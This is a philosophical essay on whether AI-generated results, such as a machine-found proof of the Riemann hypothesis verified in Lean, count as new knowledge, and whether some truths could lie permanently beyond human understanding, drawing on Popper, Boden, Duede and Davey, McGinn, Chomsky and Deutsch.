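# Whether AI can produce new knowledge, and whether that knowledge can stay beyond human understanding

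## What is being asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now settle questions that people had posed but could not answer, most visibly in mathematics, and some of the answers are ones that no one can follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. Software has confirmed every step, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge himself does not yet fully understand the argument, the Hindustan Times reported.

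Cases like this raise two questions. Is such an output new knowledge, and could some of it stay beyond human understanding forever? The questions are easy to confuse, because anyone who thinks knowledge requires someone to understand it will let the second decide the first. If they are kept separate, people could be entitled to believe a result that no one will ever understand.

New knowledge is, roughly, a true and well-supported result that no person had before, though it is disputed whether a person must also understand it. Without that requirement, AI produced new knowledge years ago, since AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced many structures that nobody had. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay on an OpenAI model's disproof of a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, sets a stricter standard. The result should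 be verifiably true and not trivial, people should have tried and failed to find it, and the system should not have been built for that single problem.

### Knowing that, knowing why, and knowing how the machine got there

In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, the philosopher Eamon Duede compares several ways of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer can take them in order, adding 2 to 1, then 3 to the result, and so on until it reaches 5,050. Anyone who trusts the computer now knows that the total is 5,050. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss instead paired the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on down to 50 + 51. Each of the fifty pairs adds up to 101, so the total has to be 50 × 101. A picture can show the same thing. Dots stacked in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 form a triangle, and two such triangles, one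 of them upside down, fit together into a rectangle of 100 by 101 dots, half of which is 5,050.

Someone who has seen the pairing knows why the total is what it is, and can do things that someone who knows only the total cannot. For example, they can add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost at once, because these form 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001, giving 500,500.

Knowing how the machine found its answer is also different from understanding why the answer is right. In the case of the sum, the user knows exactly how the computer found the total, because it just added, but is no closer to seeing why the total comes out as it does. The reverse happened with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Mathematicians rewrote it until it was clear, so people can follow why the conjecture fails, but they learn very little from it about what went on inside the model. The computational biologist Matthew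 Carter makes the same distinction in *The Legibility Problem*. He worries about whether people will understand what AI systems produce, and he separates this from the effort to see what happens inside them.

The extra thing Gauss had was understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) begins with how easy it can be to know something. A person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. Understanding is about how things connect. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and tell how changing one part will affect the others.

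In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains in going from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did. An answer at least as old as Aristotle is that they learn the cause, but that seems too little. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, cited in the encyclopedia, a reliable source tells someone that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. She now knows the cause, but she will keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull could have that effect.

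The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks offered something closer to a test. They held that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) adopts this account with some changes. Together, these accounts describe understanding as grasping why something is so, which a person shows by explaining it, predicting what would change if a condition changed, and using the idea elsewhere.

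The stress on what a person can do is deliberate, because abilities are harder to fake than the feeling of understanding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who did much to shape the modern theory of scientific explanation, thought understanding was a psychological by-product of science and of no interest to philosophy. He had a point about the feeling, which bad explanations can produce as well as good ones. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how the pedals drive a bicycle forward and turn out to be badly wrong.

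Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Part of the difficulty is that understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. Someone can learn that the next train arrives at 4:15 just by being told. The classicist Myles Burnyeat denied that understanding can be passed on this way. Others reply that it sometimes can, provided the listener already has the right concepts. For example, if you are told "traffic", you understand why your friend is late. With a machine's results, most of the difficulty is that people may not have the concepts they need.

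### The machines

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An input, such as a chess position, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer gives an output. The layers in between often show no pattern a person can recognise, as Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* notes.

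A neural network gets its weights from training rather than from a programmer. The network produces an answer for an example, a formula measures how wrong the answer is, and an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network computes something close to whatever rule generated the examples. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) distinguishes the training procedure from the finished network, a distinction that popular accounts tend to blur. The procedure is well understood, and students write it themselves in a first course. Every weight in the finished network is visible, but in general nobody can state the rule by which the weights together turn inputs into outputs.

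A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by doing this repeatedly. Developers then train it further on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, rewarding successful attempts. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples.

A program can learn a game by self-play, without human examples. It starts with only the rules and plays against itself, and training shifts its weights towards the moves that led to wins. Carter writes that DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in under four hours and went on to beat every rival. Any ideas it has about chess were therefore not copied from people.

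A proof checker belongs to an older style of computing. It takes a formal proof, written in a language strict enough for a computer to check each step, and confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that every later line follows from earlier ones by a standard rule. Duede and Davey point out that a user could say at any moment exactly what the program is doing, for instance that it is on inference 15,435 and is verifying that someone who has established "A" and "if A then B" may write down "B". Lean is the checker most mathematicians now use, and its kernel, the part that does the checking, is a small piece of code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers guard against bugs in the kernel by writing versions of it in several languages, because the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all of them.

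The proof checker Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. The one job left for people is to make sure that this statement is the problem they cared about. No one has to follow the argument for the check to work, so a neural network that no one can interpret may propose a proof that no one can follow, and Lean, whose every step is clear, may then certify it.

The usual name for what is missing in the network is epistemic opacity, a term from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could not know them all. Opacity is therefore relative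 to a person. One mathematician may need to see a step spelled out that another accepts as trivial, and a process that is opaque today may not be next year unless it is essentially opaque.

### Described domains

A described domain is a field in which people have stated the problem and what counts as solving it. Examples include playing chess, proving a given theorem, and predicting a protein's shape, which a laboratory can then measure. Nearly all the evidence about machine discovery comes from such fields, as much because of method as because of what the machines can do. Training requires a score, which a described domain supplies, and outsiders need some way to tell a discovery from a plausible mistake. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came from setting a model to work on about 4,000 problems that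 people had already posed.

The domains differ in how quickly results can be checked. Lean can settle whether a proof is correct in hours or days, and medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the mathematics educator, Dwarkesh Patel remarks that AI has advanced faster in mathematics than anywhere else. The interview also discusses conceptual breakthroughs, whose worth can take a century to establish.

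Carter observes that a stronger chess engine still cannot change how the pieces move, while a stronger scientific intelligence might change the concepts people use to describe the world. The machine would then be choosing the question as well as the answer, and there is very little evidence so far about AI doing this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends much beyond mathematics and coding.

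### Four reasons for not understanding a result

"Nobody understands it" can be true for quite different reasons, and they have different prospects of a cure.

1. The result is too long. Each step may be elementary and the number of steps hopeless. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, which at a line a second, without sleep, would take more than six months to read. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s raised the same difficulty.

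2. The result needs concepts that people lack. They may lack them only for now, as Newton's contemporaries lacked the concepts of quantum mechanics, or human minds may be unable to form them at all. Philosophers call the second condition cognitive closure.

3. Nobody has yet studied it. Krenn's group uses AI to design physics experiments, and it usually takes the physicists weeks to work out why a design succeeds. A model that turns out hundreds of manuscripts at once creates a backlog, and a backlog looks from outside just like a mystery.

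4. The result contains no pattern shorter than itself. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is a kind of compression of information. Gauss's pairing fits it nicely, since it squeezes ninety-nine additions into one multiplication. The record of a thousand coin tosses allows nothing of the kind. A person can know every entry, and beyond the entries there is nothing to grasp, for a machine any more than for a person.

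Several of these can be true at once, and it is often unclear which one makes a result hard to understand. For example, a proof may be long because the theorem has no short proof, or because no one has found one yet.

### Whose understanding, and under what conditions

"Nobody understands it" can mean that no single person does or that no community does. No single person has been able to understand all of mathematics for a long time; specialists in one branch can often barely follow the summaries of papers in another, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) attributes scientific understanding to the community and adds that it lasts only if people pass it on. On this view, a community understands a long proof if its members together grasp all the parts and how they fit, even if no member could explain the whole. The community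 can lose that understanding when the relevant people retire.

Humphreys thinks that computation goes beyond the familiar division of labour in which a team shares out a proof and someone understands each piece. A large simulation does so many calculations so quickly that no person or group can in practice retrace them.

The other important qualification is "in practice", which limits understanding to what fits within real lives and institutions. "In principle" covers anything a person could understand given unlimited time, memory and help. Humphreys criticizes philosophers who say that people could in principle work out any simulation without a computer, because no one ever will. He does accept arguments about what is possible in principle when they aim to show that some knowledge is impossible, and saying that knowledge is "permanently" beyond understanding is about as strong a claim. A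 17-million-line proof made of elementary steps might stay beyond human understanding in practice for centuries and still be within it in principle. Essential opacity does not settle the matter, because Humphreys defines it by what a person's nature rules out but argues for it largely from what people cannot do in practice.

### Whether every gap can close

Krenn and Champion believe that when a machine answers a question people could not, its solution must contain ideas that people can learn from. Three arguments support this kind of view.

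The argument from inspection starts from the fact that people can examine a network's weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned, can look for ideas in the network and put them into human terms.

The argument from likeness is that machines and people learn about the same world, often from the same texts, so their concepts should be similar enough for one to learn the other's.

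The argument from time is that hard results usually become easier to understand. Mathematicians explain a new proof, shorten it and fit it into what they already know, a process they call digestion. In the announcement of the Riemann proof, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge predicts that others will simplify the proof massively, and probably soon.

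The claim that opposes all three is that people may never be able to understand some of what machines grasp. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argues that machines already take in data in a qualitatively different way, and that they may come to use concepts even more powerful than symmetry, which physicists rely on to make their theories easier to grasp. He thinks humans may never be able to understand such concepts. He writes that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat, and he sees no reason why people should be exempt from that kind of limit.

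## Whether a machine's output can count as new knowledge

People who doubt that a machine can discover anything often argue that it only gives back what someone put in. Ada Lovelace made this argument in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its purpose was to help them use what they already knew.

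Lovelace's full view was milder than this much-quoted sentence. She expected mathematicians to see their subject in a new light once they had recast it for the engine. She also noted that someone could make up arbitrary formulas and use the engine to get numbers from them that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted this would be much more than "philosophical amusement".

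The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to several versions of the objection, including the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that people cannot be certain their own work is original, since it may have grown out of what a teacher taught them or come from applying well-known principles. Critics therefore need a standard of originality that people can meet and machines cannot, though Turing's reply does not show that machines originate anything.

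Turing preferred the version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could test it. He reported that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he challenged anyone to predict its reply to an untried number from its earlier replies. A critic could credit the surprise to Turing's mind rather than to the machine, but Turing replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether a person, a book or a machine causes it.

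Turing also suggested why the objection seems convincing. Philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would add nothing to what anyone knew. In mathematics it is plainly false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for generations, yet they went more than 160 years without it.

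### The training-data version

The modern form of the objection replaces the programmer with the training data. It holds that a language model learned from text people wrote, so its output must be a rearrangement of that text. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, lists the usual slogans, including "stochastic parrots" and "autocomplete on steroids".

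A 2023 mathematical result that Duede analyses is a good test. It concerns the 6,561 points that have eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three different points add up to zero, counting in threes so that 3 is the same as 0. Nobody knows how large a cap set of these points can be, and there are far too many collections to try them all. Before the result, the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 points.

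The researchers used a language model trained to write code but not specially trained in mathematics. They gave it a program that was complete except for one function, which rates how desirable each point is to include. The model wrote the function, and the finished program used the ratings to build a collection of points. A checker rejected any collection that broke the rule and scored the rest by size. The highest-scoring programs then went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, the system had found a cap set of 512 points.

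The model had presumably seen every ingredient of that code before, but it cannot have seen a cap set of 512 points, because nobody had found one. The objection is right about where the ingredients came from, but that does not settle whether the result is new. The objection is wrong even about the ingredients in the case of AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

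The word "recombine" suggests that there is a better kind of creativity, which machines lack. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the best-known account of the kinds of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She defined creativity as the ability to come up with novel and valuable ideas, and she separated ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out Gauss's trick has an idea of the first kind, but only ideas of the second kind add to what people know.

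Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's examples include William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and Macbeth's line about sleep mending a frayed sleeve. Exploration means working within an accepted theory or style to find out what its rules allow. She thought professional scientists, even the great ones, spend nearly all their time on this. Transformation changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

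Boden thought combination was the hardest of these for a computer, though most people assume it is the easiest. A program can produce new combinations endlessly, but picking out the few worth having takes the enormous store of associations that an adult builds up over a lifetime. No AI system in 2009 had one. Language models have since acquired something like it by training on what people wrote, which is also the critics' main complaint about them.

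Exploration by computer has a longer record. From the mid-1970s, Herbert Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues developed a family of programs called BACON, which recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from measurements in earlier scientists' notebooks. Most of what the programs found was already known. Boden's more serious reservation was that the researchers had programmed BACON to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Galileo and his successors had to ask whether mathematics described falling bodies and planets at all, and she considered that the real breakthrough.

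Boden argued that a computer can transform the rules it works by, because a program can contain rules for changing its own rules. She was answering a common objection, that a computer cannot change the rules because it must follow its program. In one case she described, a team at the University of Sussex was using random variation and selection to evolve electronic circuits that oscillate. To the team's astonishment, one circuit turned out to be a crude radio receiver, which was picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour even depended on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. Nobody had asked the system for a radio or built any information about radio waves into it. Boden accepted this as a real transformation, though an accidental one, and doubted that anyone could produce such transformations on purpose.

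### Conceptual leaps

A June 2025 RAND commentary granted that AI had made huge breakthroughs in applied science but described them as computational. It said a better demonstration would be a new concept that makes people say "I get it now" when they hear it in words, and that they can build on. Its author had found no case of a language model doing anything comparable to Kekulé's insight about benzene, and did not expect an indisputable one soon.

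The proofs of 2026 resolved part of this doubt by showing that models can find important new results. It is harder to say whether any of those proofs contains a conceptual leap, partly because the commentary counts a leap only once people have understood it. The Riemann proof might contain an idea as good as Kekulé's, or it might be an immense exploration with tools that mathematicians already had. Until somebody understands the proof, nobody can tell which, and it doesn't count as a leap by this test in either case.

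There is also no sharp line between a fundamental change of rule and a minor one. Boden pointed out that any change, however small, allows things that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether it was fundamental. Such judgements can take a long time and be badly wrong. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. The lack of acknowledged leaps by language models up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that they cannot make any. To show that they cannot, a critic would need to explain why training rules it out. It is not enough to say that the models learned from existing text, because Kekulé, too, learned from existing work in chemistry.

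The objection still has some force when it comes to asking new questions. Kekulé solved a puzzle that chemists already had. A machine working in a described domain could in principle do the same by dropping an assumption that everyone else had made. But there is hardly any evidence of machines making Galileo's kind of leap, in which the question itself is new.

Duede raises a separate worry about whose creativity it was. The computer that helped to prove the four-colour theorem carried out a plan that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had devised from their knowledge of the subject. In the cap-set search, by contrast, only the checker contained any mathematics, and researchers have used the same set-up on quite different problems. Duede thinks that the method was probably creative, but that it bypassed mathematical expertise instead of extending it. That may be a loss for mathematicians, but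 it doesn't affect whether the 512 points are a discovery.

### Whether knowledge needs a knower

A result can be new without being knowledge. Many philosophers have taken knowledge to be a kind of belief, which requires somebody to hold it. Karl Popper (1968) argued in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* that this view is wrong for scientific knowledge. Besides physical objects and states of mind, he proposed a "third world" of the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He said these exist in library books whether or not anyone has them in mind.

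He supported this with a thought experiment in which a disaster destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation might recover. If the libraries are destroyed too, recovery will take many millennia. The difference between the two cases cannot be in anyone's head, since people remember equally little in both.

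Popper's other example, which is close to the case of AI, is a computer that calculates and prints a set of books of logarithms, perhaps to fifty decimal places. Libraries receive the books, but readers find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge, much as a bird's nest is a nest even if no bird has lived in it.

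His one condition was that somebody, not necessarily human, could in principle grasp the content. He imagined visitors from space deciphering the tables after the human race had died out. By that standard, a result could be knowledge even if no human could ever understand it, provided that some other kind of mind could.

Popper's standard is too generous for this question. His third world includes false theories as well as true ones, so a book of logarithms full of mistakes would belong there too. He did not much care whether others would agree to call the third world's contents knowledge. But anyone who wants to use a machine's result needs to know whether to believe it, and the fact that the result is stored somewhere does not help them decide.

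Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a dependable process, even when the believer cannot say how the process works. Most people know the temperature this way, from a thermometer they could not build. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations that no one can follow step by step, and called their view computational reliabilism. On their account, researchers can be justified in trusting such a simulation if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers can find evidence of this without retracing the calculation, by testing the software, checking whether the results hold up when the assumptions change, reviewing earlier successes and failures, and drawing on expert judgement.

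A process is reliable only for particular kinds of question. A model's track record comes from questions whose answers people can check, so it may not show how reliable the model is on questions nobody has answered. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* makes the related point that a system's accuracy so far does not guarantee its accuracy in a new domain, and that confirming it takes a check that does not rest wholly on the system itself. The problem is mild when a laboratory can measure some of a program's predictions and so support the rest, but worse when the new question differs from all those the program has been checked on.

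Others think knowledge must belong to people who can give reasons for it. Scientists have always relied on colleagues whose work they cannot follow, but those colleagues understand the work, and others can question them and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's output, no person can answer questions about it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* uses this to explain why trusting a machine differs from trusting an expert. It concedes, however, that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and says that what the community lacks is understanding.

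That concession seems right, because "giving reasons" can mean either giving evidence that something is true or explaining why it is true. Doctors who prescribe lithium cannot fully explain why it works, but they can cite the trials that showed it does. Similarly, a mathematician who says that Lean has checked the Riemann proof gives an excellent reason to believe the hypothesis without explaining why it is true. If knowledge required an explanation, doctors would not know that lithium works, which is hard to accept. Machine results can easily qualify as knowledge if a reason to believe them is enough.

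### When a computer's output alone is enough

Mathematicians have usually wanted more than a dependable source. They regard their knowledge as a priori, meaning that it rests on reasoning rather than observation or experiment. Duede and Davey ask whether someone could gain such knowledge just from a computer's report that a statement is true. Their question excludes cases where the person reads and checks the proof, since the knowledge would then come from the reading.

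Their argument begins with memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof remembers that she has already established an intermediate result, and carries on. Her theorem rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on an empirical premise about how good her memory is. Evidence that she misremembered would undermine her claim, but she does not have to test her memory before relying on it. This idea comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who called memory a rational resource. Relying on a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

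Duede and Davey extend this to some computers. Appel and Haken had reduced the four-colour theorem to a check of 1,834 basic maps. Their program went through the list just as they would have, but faster and without tiring, and at any moment they could in principle have said which map it had reached and what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. It did the mathematicians' own reasoning for them, so they could rely on it as they relied on memory. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had concluded that the theorem was now an experimental finding, since believing it meant trusting equipment. Duede and Davey disagree. Appel and Haken did have to test the program, but Duede and Davey think the tests showed only that the machine could do the reasoning, and that the reasoning itself justified the theorem.

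A neural network does not do a mathematician's reasoning for her, because she cannot say how it reaches its answers. Suppose she trains one to tell which maps four colours are enough for, and it makes no mistakes on the maps she held back to test it. She then runs it on the 1,834 maps, and it judges that four colours are enough for each. She has strong evidence for the theorem, but she cannot explain any of the network's judgements. Duede and Davey compare the network to a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. They accept that a long record of being right is a good reason to believe the genius, but deny that it gives the listener mathematical knowledge.

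A reliabilist could object that this is just a refusal to accept good evidence, but even a very accurate network may not be accurate enough to prove the theorem. If it misjudged one map in a thousand, it would probably get about two of the 1,834 wrong, and a single map wrongly passed would leave the theorem unproved.

When people can check an opaque system's output for themselves, as with the cap set of 512 points, their checking gives them a priori knowledge. For a proof too long for anyone to check, Duede and Davey suppose that the machine writes it as a series of formal steps, and that a separate, transparent program verifies each step as a person would. This checker is a rational resource, just as Appel and Haken's program was. If it reports no errors, its user knows a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the statement is true, even if no one could ever grasp the process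 that produced the proof.

The comparison with memory is probably the easiest step to reject. Reasoning requires memory but not a computer, and debugging a program seems much like calibrating a thermometer. The transparency is also only "in principle", a phrase Humphreys objects to, since nobody follows the checker through millions of steps. But rejecting the comparison changes little. The user of a proof checker still knows that the theorem is true, and knows it empirically, as people know nearly everything else in science.

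The argument does show that a proof checker can widen agreement about whether a machine's result counts as knowledge. If a model output only the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true, without a proof, at most a reliabilist could call that knowledge. If Lean then confirmed a proof, reliabilists and Duede and Davey could agree that mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true. No field outside mathematics has a check quite like this, and Duede and Davey leave open whether scientists could attach comparable checks to opaque systems in other fields.

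### Whether an unexplained result is progress

Even if an unexplained result is knowledge, people may disagree about how much science has gained from it. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, while Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. A record of a thousand coin tosses would therefore be progress for Bird but almost none for Dellsén. The reverse would be true if someone who already knew a sum learned how Gauss's pairing explains it.

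*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, a paper from October 2026, agrees with Dellsén and considers what follows if AI becomes better than people at the core tasks of research. It calls a finding verified once someone has checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or a proof checker, and understood once members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. A finding that is only verified counts as potential progress. If machines produce findings faster than people can absorb them, the share of verified findings that are understood will shrink.

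The paper supports using helpful results before anyone can explain them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and the paper argues that they could likewise use an AI-discovered treatment that had passed clinical trials. It recommends that authors who report an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why it holds, and that anyone whose argument relies on an unexplained finding say so. It also recommends that funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage and those that many other results depend on.

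The labels are easier to check than rules about how researchers may use AI, because colleagues can question someone who claims to understand a result but can't see whether a scientist consulted a model in private. However, the labels are rather crude. The paper treats understanding as a matter of degree, and Alpöge may well understand parts of the Riemann proof. The label also depends on whether any human can explain the result, while the definition of an understood finding refers to members of the community. A theorem that only one person could explain would therefore count as understood under the label, but arguably not under the definition.

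Mathematics offers a good case for Bird's account. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them would become established results if Lean confirmed a proof of it, even if nobody could explain the proof. It seems odd to call such results merely potential. Dellsén's account is also less strict than it first appears, because it includes predicting as well as explaining. AlphaFold lets biologists predict far more protein shapes than before, but it is debatable whether they now grasp how to predict them or only have a tool that does it for them.

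The disagreement matters most for a result that no one could ever understand. Calling a finding potential progress assumes that somebody might one day explain it. If people could never understand a theorem, Bird could still count it as progress from the day a checker confirmed it, but on the understanding-based account it would never become actual progress.

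## Whether anything true can lie permanently beyond human understanding

Some facts will stay unknown for reasons that have nothing to do with the human mind. In *What Kind of Creatures Are We*, the linguist Noam Chomsky gives the evolution of language as a likely example. He agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin, who concluded that people would learn virtually nothing about it because the evidence is out of reach. But if somebody did find out how language evolved, the explanation might be easy to follow. The more troubling possibility is that people would be unable to understand some explanations even if they had all the evidence.

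In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The same genes that let people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings, and he expects minds to be limited in a similar way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Some other kind of intelligence might see people fail at a question for the same reason.

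Chomsky adds that what is a mystery for humans can be instinctive for ants and bees, which navigate remarkably well. This example is weaker than the one about rats, because an ant can find its way home but cannot explain how. It has an ability that people lack, but not an understanding.

Other philosophers have reached similar views. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's make-up limits which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. According to Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Thomas Nagel argued that there could be properties people can never grasp, since a thing can exist whether or not anyone can conceive of it. McGinn went further and thought he could identify one.

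### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, such as what an electron is. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot conceive of them, and McGinn saw no reason to assume that human minds can grasp everything.

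The comparison with animals makes permanent limits on human understanding plausible, but it does not identify any. McGinn's example is how the brain produces consciousness.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how the brain gives rise to consciousness.
2. People could form a concept of that property only by examining their own experience, or by observing the brain and inferring what would explain their observations.
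3. Examining their own experience does not show people how it depends on the brain.
4. Observing the brain reveals only things laid out in space, which could never explain consciousness, and the concepts that people infer from those observations cannot explain it either.
5. Therefore people cannot form a concept of the property, although it exists.

McGinn defended the first premise by comparing consciousness with life. Life arose from lifeless matter, so there must be some natural account of how it did, whether or not people can find it. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which McGinn supported with an account of where theoretical concepts come from. For example, people arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining things like ordinary objects, only smaller. He thought that explaining physical events in the brain would likewise require only more physical properties, never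 one that also explained experience.

An obvious objection to this premise is that researchers can ask people what they are experiencing while measuring their brains, and look for a theory that accounts for both the reports and the measurements. McGinn argues against each source of concepts separately, and says little about what people might infer from the two together.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's later book on the subject, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) complained that McGinn had declared the problem insoluble without looking at the concepts researchers were developing. McGinn had said that an explanation would need a level of description that was neither experience nor brain hardware. Dennett replied that cognitive science already had one, which describes the mind as software.

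Arias Domínguez (2019) calls the closure thesis an intuition rather than a proper argument in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*. That seems a little unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, which does have premises. But McGinn supports the fourth premise partly by challenging readers to imagine any observable property of the brain that would remove the mystery, which he doubts they can do. People are often bad at imagining future science. McGinn himself mentions that John Locke thought a true science of matter was forever out of reach, and now appears to have been wrong.

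Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument does not apply to mathematics. He remarked that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection, and suggested that a mind that formed all its concepts without relying on either might be able to solve the problem of consciousness. So he gives no reason to think that any proof is beyond human understanding. A claim that humans could never understand some machine-made theory in physics or biology would need a separate argument about that theory.

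McGinn's account of such a limit also applies to other problems. He held that a much more intelligent species would still be stuck if it formed concepts as humans do, because the difficulty lies in the type of concept needed, not in the answer's complexity. Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, describes this as the possibility that people are "smart in the wrong way". People can sometimes shorten a long explanation or divide it among themselves, but neither would give them a type of concept that none of them can form.

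### Deutsch's argument from universal computation

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. In the main passage, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if human brains are short of speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

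Deutsch thinks human brains are already universal computers, meaning they can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He therefore thinks time and memory are all that people could lack. He regards the idea of a deeper inability as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. McGinn would deny this, because he thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that people cannot grasp.

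Deutsch's argument is a good reply to Chomsky's truism. An animal's design restricts what it can grow into, but a laptop has fixed circuits too, and it can run any program that fits in its memory. Chomsky has answered Deutsch by pointing out that infinite does not mean limitless. English has infinitely many sentences, and none of them is Greek. That would work against someone who claimed only that people can have infinitely many ideas. But a universal computer can do every computation that any other computer can, so there is none that another computer can do and it can't.

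The weak point is the step from running a computation to understanding it. Someone with enough paper could spend many years working through every calculation AlphaZero makes in choosing a move, and arrive at a superb move with no idea why it is good. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the same point about the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become enormous. He says he could probably calculate one of them with an endless notebook and endless time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result.

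Deutsch could reply that the person with the paper has not yet found the explanation in the calculations. That may be true, but universality guarantees only that she can do the calculations, not that she will ever find the explanation. The online *Book Review* of his book reports that Deutsch calls an explanation good if it accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. Someone who has merely followed the steps cannot tell which of them could change without spoiling the move, so by this standard she doesn't know what makes the explanation good.

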